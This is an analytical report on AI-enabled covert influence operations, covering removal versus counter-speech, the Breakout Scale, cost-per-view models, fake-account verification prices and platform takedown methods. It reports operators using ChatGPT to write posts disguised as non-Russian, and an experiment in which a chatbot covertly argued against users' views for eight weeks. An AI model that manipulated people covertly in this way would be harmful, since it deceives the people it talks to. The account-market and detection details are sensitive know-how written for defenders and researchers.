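# Counter-speech and removal as responses to AI-enabled influence operations

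## What influence operations are and how defenders respond

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments and hired marketing firms run them, usually through fake social media accounts, invented news sites or front organisations. Defenders can respond in two broad ways. Removal, or takedown, means deleting or banning the accounts, pages, channels or websites that an operation uses. Counter-speech means responding with warnings beforehand, corrections afterwards, public exposure, or a volume of accurate content. Generative AI now lets operators produce convincing posts that used to need a fluent writer, at almost no cost.

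### Hidden sources, false claims and open propaganda

Influence operations are defined by deception about their source. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, bans the people who run these operations from its services and publishes what it finds. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. The content does not have to be false, so a network of fake American personas posting accurate crime statistics would qualify. A man who forwards a bogus cure to his family because he believes in it would not, since he is not hiding who he is or what he intends.

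Researchers call a falsehood misinformation when the person sharing it believes it, and disinformation when people spread it knowingly. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In Jackson and Smith's collection *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations* (2022), the Taiwan-based analyst Harpre Ke traced a claim that the coronavirus combined SARS and AIDS. It began on a WeChat page in March 2020 and reached Facebook in traditional Chinese, English and Indonesian, by then credited to doctors at a Taiwanese hospital. Ke concluded that whoever ran the first page lied deliberately, assuming that nobody invents such a claim by accident, but could not tell whether most of the people who passed it on knew it was false. Removing the reposts along with the original disinformation may therefore silence people who are merely wrong.

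Open propaganda may be just as slanted as an influence operation, but its audience knows who is speaking. Propaganda scholars classify material by source as white (openly acknowledged), grey (unclear) or black (falsely attributed). Bastos (2019) found all three among the Twitter accounts of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm", which ran openly pro-Russian profiles alongside fake local news outlets and fake Black Lives Matter activists. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in its 2025 cases, the European Union's diplomatic service classed 9.5% as official or state-controlled and 90.5% as covert (EEAS, 2026). However, most of the covert channels are "state-aligned" ones that the service has not attributed to anyone, and a sincere blogger who agrees with Moscow could look much the same from outside.

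Platforms have mostly avoided ruling on truth by judging conduct. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities, whatever they say. This approach also fits the legal position. The European External Action Service (EEAS) describes foreign manipulation as "mostly non-illegal", so platforms usually have to base removals on their own rules.

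### The stages of an operation

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into ten links of a "kill chain", an idea from cybersecurity. Operators acquire assets (email addresses, accounts, web domains, sometimes an office) and disguise them. They gather information, plan, test a platform's defences and evade detection. They post indiscriminately or to a chosen audience, sometimes break into other people's accounts, and take steps to survive a takedown. Few operations go through all ten links. Breaking any one link disrupts at least part of the operation, and breaking an early one spares the audience the later stages.

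Nimmo and Hutchins included only what an investigator can observe, so their chain leaves out the operator's strategic goal and the audience's response. Comparing removal with counter-speech requires both, so this report uses a coarser sequence of five stages: goal, content, accounts, distribution, and pick-up by real people or media. The Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026 went through all five.

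The campaign's goal is inferred from its output. It promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose index of national "sovereignty" presented Russia favourably and whose country reports attacked France, Germany and the EU. ChatGPT wrote social media posts and comments for the campaign, under instructions to hide any sign of a Russian author. Of 36 of the institute's scholarly articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of other people's work. One paper on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

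The operators had a website with an Israeli street address, a dozen Telegram channels, and other profiles, some in the institute's name and some that looked like ordinary users. They posted links to the material on five platforms and replied to real writers on Substack, asking them to follow the institute. Typical posts drew few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

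Each response affects a different part of this sequence. A ban by an AI company mainly affects content. In the Burke case, it stopped the promotional posts but not the copied articles, which had never needed a model. Operators also use chatbots to research targets, write internal reports and fix code, so a ban can slow several stages a little. It cannot stop them from using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the developer has no user account to close.

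Platforms remove accounts. Friction is any added cost, delay or step in creating accounts, buying advertisements or sharing posts, so it affects both accounts and distribution. Requiring phone verification for every profile adds a cost to each account an operator creates. Making readers tap through a prompt before sharing slows the spread of posts the account has already published.

Counter-speech aims to influence the audience. Prebunking, or inoculation, shows people a weakened example of a false claim or manipulation technique to warn them before they encounter the real one. Correction, or debunking, comes after exposure and shows people that a claim already in circulation is false. Flooding, which influence operators also use, means publishing so much content that it crowds out rival content in feeds, search results or chatbot answers. It takes effect at the moment of exposure or later.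 Discernment is how well people tell false or manipulative content from sound content, and prebunking and correction should both be judged by whether they improve it rather than making people distrust everything.

Platforms can delete a network without any of its targets knowing, but a warning or correction works only if it reaches those targets and they pay attention to it.

### The Breakout Scale

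Defenders also need to know which operations deserve the effort. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) proposed six categories based on how many platforms an operation's content is on and how many communities it has reached. A community here is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. OpenAI rated the Category One example below; the other ratings are Nimmo's own, from a 2022 chapter in Jackson and Smith.

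| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Posts on X falsely alleging that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, with little or no engagement |
| Two | Several platforms but no breakout from the first community, or one platform and several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually drew no real readers |
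| Three | Several platforms, several communities on each | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage in late 2020, when its content began to break out among influencers in four places, from Hong Kong to Venezuela |
| Four | Mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency trolls |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians and other high-profile people | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, unveiling leaked trade papers that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
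| Six | A policy response, other concrete action, or violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

Nimmo ranks a celebrity above a newspaper because a political candidate who repeats a story sets off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star carries it to people who never follow the news. Media coverage counts as a breakout if it brings a claim, unchallenged, to people who had not seen it, even if the coverage doesn't endorse the claim.

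The ratings describe an operation at a given moment better than they describe a whole campaign. Secondary Infektion was in Category Two for almost its entire run but jumped straight to Category Five with one leak, weeks before a general election. Investigators could attribute the leak to the operation only because they had catalogued its operators' habits while it was failing, so a low rating is a poor reason to stop monitoring an operation.

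The scale matters for counter-speech because publicity can raise an operation's category. Nimmo suggests watching a Category One or Two operation until its attribution is firm. At Category Three, he would tell the platforms first and wait to tell the public, since a news story could push the operation into Category Four. At Category Five or Six, prompt exposure makes more sense because the audience has already seen the material. Removal seldom risks raising an operation's category unless the platform announces it.

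### Why outcomes are hard to measure

Nimmo says that his scale gauges potential impact. An operation that many people see may still fail, although one that nobody sees certainly has. Posts, views, engagement, belief and behaviour such as voting are separate quantities, and there is less evidence for each than for the one before it.

Posts are the easiest to count, but even that count is skewed. The EEAS recorded about 43,000 pieces of content in 540 incidents during 2025, with 88% on X. It attributes this partly to the ease of creating fake accounts on X and partly to X's data being easier to obtain than that of most other large platforms, which restrict access. View counts depend largely on what platforms choose to disclose, and a view may come from another fake account.

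Engagement, used here to mean the audience's response (likes, replies, shares), looks like a firmer measure but has the same weakness. The response that matters comes from the authentic audience, meaning real people who see or engage with the content, rather than from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a Chinese network in which the only replies to a post often came from other accounts in the same network. Real replies can also mislead when they come from people calling the post a fake. Nimmo and Hutchins use "engagement" differently, for any attempt by an operation to interact with outsiders, successful or not.

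Most threat reports stop at this point, and some treat engagement as a measure of effect. EEAS infers limited overall impact from the low organic engagement of AI-made material. That inference is reasonable for a spam post nobody opened, but weaker for an article in a real publication, where readers rarely react visibly. In October 2026, OpenAI rated an Iranian operation Category Four and a Russian one Category Five, after years in which few cases had risen above One or Two (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles under fake bylines. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that their social media activity attracted little attention, yet one of the outlets that ran the articles had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Neither the rating nor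 the number of likes measures how many readers changed their view of the war.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale has a further gap, because it suits campaigns designed to go viral but misses those built on relationships and slow integration into a community. Its leading example is an influence-for-hire service that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in April 2025. A persona that spends a year befriending forty members of a local group might never be rated above Category One.

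Showing that an operation changed belief or behaviour requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only behavioural change measured against such a counterfactual counts as influence, and that narratives, networks and platform metrics matter only if they help to estimate it. Almost nobody has that comparison for a live operation. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta still treats it as an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion at all. Defences are hard to judge for the same reason, since a platform that deletes a network at Category Two cannot show what the network would have become. Experiments can measure belief directly, but usually with volunteers who know they are in a study.

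Overstating the effect also does harm. In 2018, after losing about a hundred Instagram accounts shortly before the US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency announced that it had already swung the vote. Nimmo and Hutchins call this perception hacking. People ridiculed the claim, but it would have helped the agency if they had believed it.

### From the troll farm to the first AI reports

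University of Melbourne's *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023) dates the Internet Research Agency's work for the Russian government from 2013 to 2018. The agency began with rented offices in Saint Petersburg and used advertising heavily in 2015 and 2016. Russian military intelligence ran a separate operation in 2016. Its officers stole emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, published them through a front called DCLeaks, and used an invented freelancer, "Alice Donovan", to place articles with real news sites. Together, the two operations made foreign interference a public issue and pushed platforms to build investigative teams.

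Other states' operations soon came to light. In August 2019 Twitter released data on 940 accounts that it linked to the Chinese state, and in June 2020 it released data on another 23,750. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in Jackson and Smith, found that many of the first batch had advertised things like Indonesian IT support before they switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The analysts suspected that a proxy had bought existing accounts.

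By 2020, operators were already using AI, though not to write. The Internet Research Agency's fake news site PeaceData used computer-generated faces for its invented editors, but it had to recruit and pay unwitting freelancers to write articles in natural English. Operators also often replaced what defenders took down. After Meta blocked the first web domains of Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European newspapers, the operators created hundreds more.

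Language models removed the need for influence operations to hire freelancers. On 30 May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's launch, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) gave OpenAI's first account of which operations were using its models. OpenAI had banned accounts tied to five operations in three months, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and found that its services had not significantly increased their audiences. None of the five relied on AI alone. Ben Nimmo, who by then led OpenAI's investigations, said in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China* that the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". They could produce content but lacked a credible way to get it seen. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding that its services had little effect, though Meta had reported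 the day before that AI had not impaired its own ability to disrupt such networks.

It is unclear whether cheap AI-generated text favours counter-speech, removal, or neither. If distribution is the main constraint on influence operations, removal should remain effective, because it takes away accounts and the audiences they have gathered, which a language model cannot replace just by generating more text. That advantage shrinks if models also make fake personas cheap to run and hard to detect. Defenders who prefer counter-speech can generate warnings and corrections just as cheaply, but readers have no more time than before, and corrections compete with everything else for their attention. Neither side may gain much, and the advantage may stay with whoever already has an audience that trusts them.

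## What cheap generation changes in the cost of an operation

How much operators gain from cheap text depends on how much they were spending on text before. A rough formula separates that cost from the others:

Cost per authentic view = (g + a/n) / v

Reaching one person once costs an operator (g + a/n)/v, where g is the cost of making one post, a is the price of an account, n is the number of posts the account makes before a platform removes it, and v is the number of views each post gets from real people. The operator pays for an account only once, so the account adds a/n to the cost of each post.

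### A worked example

Suppose an account costs $0.10 and makes 20 posts before removal, so it adds $0.005 to the cost of each post. If a person writes the posts at $0.50 each, each post costs $0.505 in total, 99% of which is labour. If a language model writes them at $0.001 each, the total falls to $0.006, five-sixths of which is the account. The table shows what happens if the platform removes every account after a single post.

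| | Cost per post, 20 posts per account | Cost per post, 1 post per account | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes (g = $0.50) | $0.505 | $0.600 | up 19% |
| A model writes (g = $0.001) | $0.006 | $0.101 | up about 17-fold |

Faster removal raises the automated operation's cost per post by a much larger proportion than the human-written operation's, but the automated operation still pays less. Even when it loses every account after one post, it pays a fifth of what the human-written operation paid per post when its accounts lasted. To push its cost back up to $0.505 per post through removal alone, platforms would have to stop about four accounts in five before they posted anything. Higher account prices could do the same, but an account that lasts 20 posts would have to cost about $10.

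The values of g and n are illustrative, though there is some evidence for both. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses press reports of wages and workloads at Russian troll farms to estimate that a human-written post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with a mean of $0.44. A short post from a commercial language model cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024 at 2023 prices.

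Those model prices assume that nobody checks the output, but Musser thought most operators would keep a person to review and lightly edit the drafts. If a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer and throws away half the drafts, g is about $0.18. Cutting n from 20 to 1 then raises the cost per post by about half. The 17-fold figure applies only to operations that use almost no human labour.

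Such operations are now feasible. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in late 2025. ChatGPT wrote the posts, other tools made matching images and videos, and software published them through fake accounts on every platform in the study, with no human involvement after the initial set-up. The team also bought fake likes, comments and shares. Five weeks later, about half of the roughly 30,000 accounts that had delivered them were still online. An account that posts once a day would make 35 posts in that time, so 20 is not a high value for n, although these accounts were selling engagement rather than running a political campaign.

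Cheap generation does not by itself raise v. The automated posts in the example cost 84 times less, but if each one gets 84 times fewer real views, the operator pays the same per real view. Removal also lowers v, because a replacement account starts without the old one's followers. The formula treats n and v as separate, so it understates the damage to an operation when a platform removes an account with real followers.

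It also leaves out proxies (servers that disguise where an operator is connecting from), aged accounts and staff. Aged accounts have become a product. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which the company believes someone was storing as "pre-aged inventory" for later use.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 at its height in 2016 and produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, or two to three per person. Musser cites sources saying that troll-farm employees write five to 25 posts an hour. Either the weekly count misses most of the output, or the staff spent most of their time on other work that a language model would not necessarily replace.

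Advertising can also cost far more than text. Meta removed a pro-Russian network run from France and Spain that had spent around $21,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The same money would have paid for about 21 million posts at $0.001 each. The operators evidently thought being seen was worth more than posting more.

### What a fake account costs

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index provides the most detailed evidence on the price of getting a fake account past a platform's phone check. Platforms usually text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors receive these codes on banks of thousands of SIM cards and sell them. The Cambridge researchers identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate the index from four at a time and hold the others in reserve. The index covers more than 500 platforms in every country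 and records both the price and the number of verifications each vendor has in stock.

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) analysed twelve months of this data, from July 2024 to July 2025, in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. The Jerusalem Post names the four vendors in the data as SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA. The prices below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column applies the formula to each price, assuming a model-written post and an account that lasts 20 posts.

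| Verification for | Average price | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $0.248 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $0.163 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.014 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.006 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.005 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $0.052 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 | $0.046 |
| X or Instagram, all countries | $0.10 | $0.006 |

Verifications averaged $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn and $0.12 for Amazon. Meta, Grindr and Shopify were among the cheapest, at $0.08. Even at the Japanese price, an automated post costs about half as much as a human-written post did with a ten-cent account. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

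Accounts verified in Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID, so ID requirements are one way to raise a. On most platforms, an operator can avoid the high price by registering accounts in a cheaper country. A Facebook account verified in Russia can post about an American election, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy accounts with local numbers.

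That difference may explain why account prices rose before elections on some platforms but not others. The researchers examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. The price of a Telegram account rose by an average of 12% and that of a WhatsApp account by 15%, but they found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the rises to demand from influence operations. This is plausible, but the researchers could not tell from prices who was buying, and scammers or ordinary campaign marketers may also want more local numbers at election time. The rises are also small. On WhatsApp, a 15% rise adds less than a cent to the cost of each post if the account lasts for 20 posts.

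List prices understate the real cost when verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to open US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Anton Dek, the lead author, attributes much of the gap to the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data linking them to a bulk provider, and many platforms now block them. Numbers from physical SIM cards look like any other customer's. If a vendor charges for failed attempts, a 21% success rate raises the cost of a ten-cent verification to nearly fifty cents.

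The index does not adequately cover the best-funded operators. Dek says that state actors often rely on their own closed infrastructure, although he suspects that they still outsource some of the work to this market. The index also includes only the price of phone verification, and an operator needs more than that to run a believable account.

### What operators have done with AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) reports that networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022. The practice now looks nearly universal. Meta found generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic network it described in August 2026, which it called a meaningful change from a year earlier.

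Some networks used AI for little more than profile photos, while others automated most of their production. One Russian network gave its invented people matching photos, videos, biographies and research articles. A commercial operation in Israel connected an AI company's model to clusters of fake accounts, which wrote relevant comments under posts from the operation's main accounts to make them look popular. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts in that case. Meta says its behavioural detection still works against such networks, but it can report only on the ones it detected.

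*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine campaigns for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, and concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of production while quality stayed low. Typical faults were stiff synthetic presenters, garbled text and watermarks left on profile pictures. One network, which Graphika calls Falsos Amigos, recycled articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and hid their source, but left the CGTN logo on some thumbnails. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts drew minimal engagement.

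Sloppy campaigns are easier to catch, so a sample of exposed ones probably makes the average campaign look worse than it is. Engagement figures may also undercount the audience these campaigns reached. Shadow Play, a pro-Chinese network of at least 30 YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers with its AI-narrated videos. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy count it as a failure with real audiences because few of the comments on the videos looked genuine. The views may not be real either, since Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 would buy 156,000 fake views on X.

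Some operators seem to have stopped competing on volume. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X across 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of posts fell by half, while the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. The median number of languages used by pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six, probably through machine translation. More of these accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would.

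If generation were the main constraint, cheaper generation should have produced more posts. The company suggests that operators are trying to stand out from AI-made junk and avoid bot detection. But its method may explain part of the pattern, because it counted accounts that persist over time and left out "burner" accounts made to push a single story, where cheap mass production would be most likely to appear. If X became better at removing hyperactive accounts, the remaining ones would also look calmer and more human, even if operators hadn't changed their strategy.

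The typical account in the study received one like, share or other response for every three to 50 posts. In each year, though, about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post. Some of those responses came from other fake accounts, but many were real. If every post costs $0.006, a response costs between 2 and 30 cents for a typical account and about 0.03 cents for one of the outliers, because of the following the outliers have built up.

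An operator without a following can try to reach other people's followers. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found in an analysis for the NATO centre's study that newer fake accounts spend less time boosting one another and more time commenting under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians. AI makes this practical because software can find a popular post and write a fitting reply in the right language within minutes. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles in the online discussion of Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025 and judged 22% of them to be fake. Commenting under popular posts is an attempt to raise v in the formula without first building an audience, and it is probably a more important use of AI than writing extra posts for an account nobody reads.

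### How persuasive AI-written propaganda is

Language models could write persuasive propaganda before ChatGPT existed. In December 2021, for a study published as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three new articles on the topic of each one. They gave it a sentence or two containing the original's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate.

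They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main claim of each article, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 version and 47.4% of those who read the original.

A little human help made the GPT-3 articles about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and leaving them out raised agreement to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the figure for the original propaganda. With better-written prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates what a propagandist could expect, because the researchers picked the best articles using the survey results, and a propagandist would have to guess.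 The effects are also large partly because participants were given a whole article to read in a survey, and most had probably never thought about claims such as Saudi Arabia paying for part of the US–Mexico border wall.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, the site copied stories from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite them with a slant. Careless operators left fragments of their instructions in the published text, which let the researchers date the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the pre-AI period, and the site covered a wider range of topics. In a survey of 880 Americans about 20 of the site's articles on the war in Ukraine, the AI-written articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers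 rated the site as equally credible.

The researchers could not rule out other changes at the site around the same time. More importantly for the cost model, DC Weekly had not paid people to write most of its articles before it used AI. It had copied them, which was already nearly free, so g hardly fell. AI gave the operators text that no longer turned up in a search for the original, and it let them add their own slant to articles from mainstream outlets. The site's main successes were a dozen or so invented stories, such as one about President Zelenskyy buying yachts, which members of the US Congress repeated. The routine articles mainly made the site look like a newspaper, so that the invented stories would seem to come from a respectable source.

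More recent experiments test conversations instead of articles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg's team, found that long conversations packed with information shifted political attitudes most. Defenders can use the same ability to talk people out of false beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could change what people do. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant in the treatment group to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

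In the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to supply information on the issue changed attitudes the most, but ranked last of eight strategies for getting people to sign the petition. The chatbot affected attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and signing mainly among those who did. Mobilising sympathisers may therefore be easier for an operation than converting opponents, and studies that measure only opinions would miss this. However, signing a petition is a small act, and the participants were paid to take part in the conversation.

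### Winning an audience outside the experiment

Both of Hackenburg's teams warn that people may not choose to have such conversations outside a paid survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited 3,160 American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

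The eight weeks of stealth moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the stealth effect was 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the open conversation was 21 percentage points. The stealth effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot's home page, and the share reached 60% by the end.

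Lack of exposure cannot fully explain the difference. Even if the entire effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect among them would be only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark designed to avoid suspicion is probably a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to the subject. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, before it could fade.

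Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of finding an audience for a persuasive chatbot. In their survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a person or a real campaign advertisement. They then spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people outside the survey to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation, but with advertising included, each conversation cost $3.68. They estimated that persuading one voter this way would cost $74, or about $73 if the model were free.

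Cheaper ways of recruiting people brought the chatbot's estimated cost down to as little as $48 per persuaded voter, against $100 for conventional video advertising. That comparison depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a video advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they surveyed. With the median guess of 14%, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

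These studies do not cover the case closest to an influence operation, in which a fake person on a social network starts arguing with strangers. The operator would not need to buy advertisements to begin a conversation or wait for a chatbot user to raise the right subject. But each conversation would require an account that looks like a real person's and stays online long enough to get a reply.

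## Removing accounts and networks from platforms

How long a fake account stays online depends mainly on the platform that hosts it. Platforms delete most fake accounts automatically. In its filing under the EU's disinformation code, Meta reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, it estimated that fake accounts rose from about 4% to 5% of Facebook's daily users. A jump in removals may therefore mean only that people are opening more fake accounts.

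Influence operations are a tiny part of this total. Of the twelve networks with figures in Meta's August 2026 threat report, eleven had fewer than 150 accounts, Pages and groups. Automated filters are badly suited to finding something so rare. On a platform with three billion users, a filter that wrongly flagged one genuine account in 10,000 would flag 300,000 real people, more than 200 for every account in the largest of the twelve networks. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes how expert investigators detect new behaviour and automated systems keep known operators out. Those systems make mistakes, and Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that Meta blamed system errors for restricting several political accounts in autumn 2026.

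### The steps of a takedown

A takedown starts with a lead, which may come from an automated flag, the platform's own research or an outside report. Meta found the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute after OpenAI shared what it knew about them.

Investigators then look for signals that connect the suspicious accounts to others. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) lists technical signals that only platforms can see: IP addresses (which roughly locate a connection), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. Outsiders can often see behavioural signals too, such as when accounts were created, what hours they post and whose posts they promote.

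Investigators map the network by following such connections from one account to the next. A single shared signal is weak evidence, since a family may share a computer and thousands of strangers may repeat a slogan. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when a hundred accounts were opened within minutes of each other, connect through the same servers and promote the same three Pages.

Attribution, or working out who runs the network, is a separate problem. DiResta, who spent years analysing takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, notes that a platform might be convinced by technical signals that a network operated from China without knowing who ran it or whether the government directed it. The platform can still act because the false identities break its rules. Some of Meta's attributions name a company, while others refer only to "individuals" in a country.

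The platform then tries to remove the whole network at once. If it deleted accounts one at a time, the operators could see which ones it had found and move their activity to the rest. Afterwards it may publish indicators, such as the web domains and account names the operation used, so that other companies can search for them. Meta posts its indicators on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data. Finally, the platform watches for the operators to come back, using automated and manual checks to remove new accounts that it can connect to the old network.

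### Why text is a poor guide

None of these steps depends on whether a post reads as machine-written. That helps explain Meta's view that behavioural detection still works against networks that use AI. Meta says it found the AI-using networks in its August 2026 report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which it calls "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

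An Israeli influence-for-hire network used AI-written comments to make its main accounts look popular, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". A reader would have had little reason to suspect any one comment. The comments were more suspicious as a group, because dozens of strangers seldom devote themselves to the same few accounts, and better writing does not hide this pattern.

The case also shows the limits of detection, because the network had built a following before Meta removed it. By then, about 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts and about 32,500 followed its Pages. Many of the followers may have been fake, but the operators had spent only about $100 on advertisements, so they had gained followers some other way.

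*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large set of measurements of what coordinated accounts do. The researchers studied posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026 and identified 1,065,150 accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts used wordings that several accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted repeatedly. By this definition, 734,173 were coordinated. The table compares them with the other Chinese-language accounts.

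| | Coordinated accounts | Other Chinese-language accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from first to last post | 1.8 days | about 10 months |
| Median spread of posting times over the day | 2.69 bits | 3.69 bits |
| Different accounts mentioned by a typical heavy user | 9, in 2,465 mentions | 428, in 1,550 mentions |
| Mentions that went to coordinated accounts | 55% | 5% |
| Later suspended by X | 96.8% | 22% |

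The second row uses entropy, a measure of how evenly an account's posts are spread over 24 hours. A score of 2.69 bits is equivalent to posting evenly over about six and a half hours, and 3.69 bits to about 13 hours. The researchers warn that this difference is too small to separate the groups by itself. The number of people an account mentions and the rate at which new accounts appeared distinguish the groups far better. The median time between the creation of one coordinated account and the next was 8.9 seconds.

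Although these signals are behavioural, Ichikawa and colleagues first identified the accounts by their text, and that method is already fragile. The most common wording appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the researchers removed superficial differences such as emoji and spacing. A language model can reword the sentence itself, and the researchers acknowledge that they would miss any operation that did this. The accounts in their sample are therefore crude partly because of how the researchers searched for them.

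### What repeated removal did to Doppelganger

Doppelganger, the Russian operation that imitated European newspapers, has faced more sustained removal than almost any other. In 2022, Meta first reported it and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. The operators kept coming back, but they could do less on Facebook and Instagram. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* cites Meta's early 2024 report that the operators had stopped linking to imitation news sites from its apps and no longer had invented media brands there.

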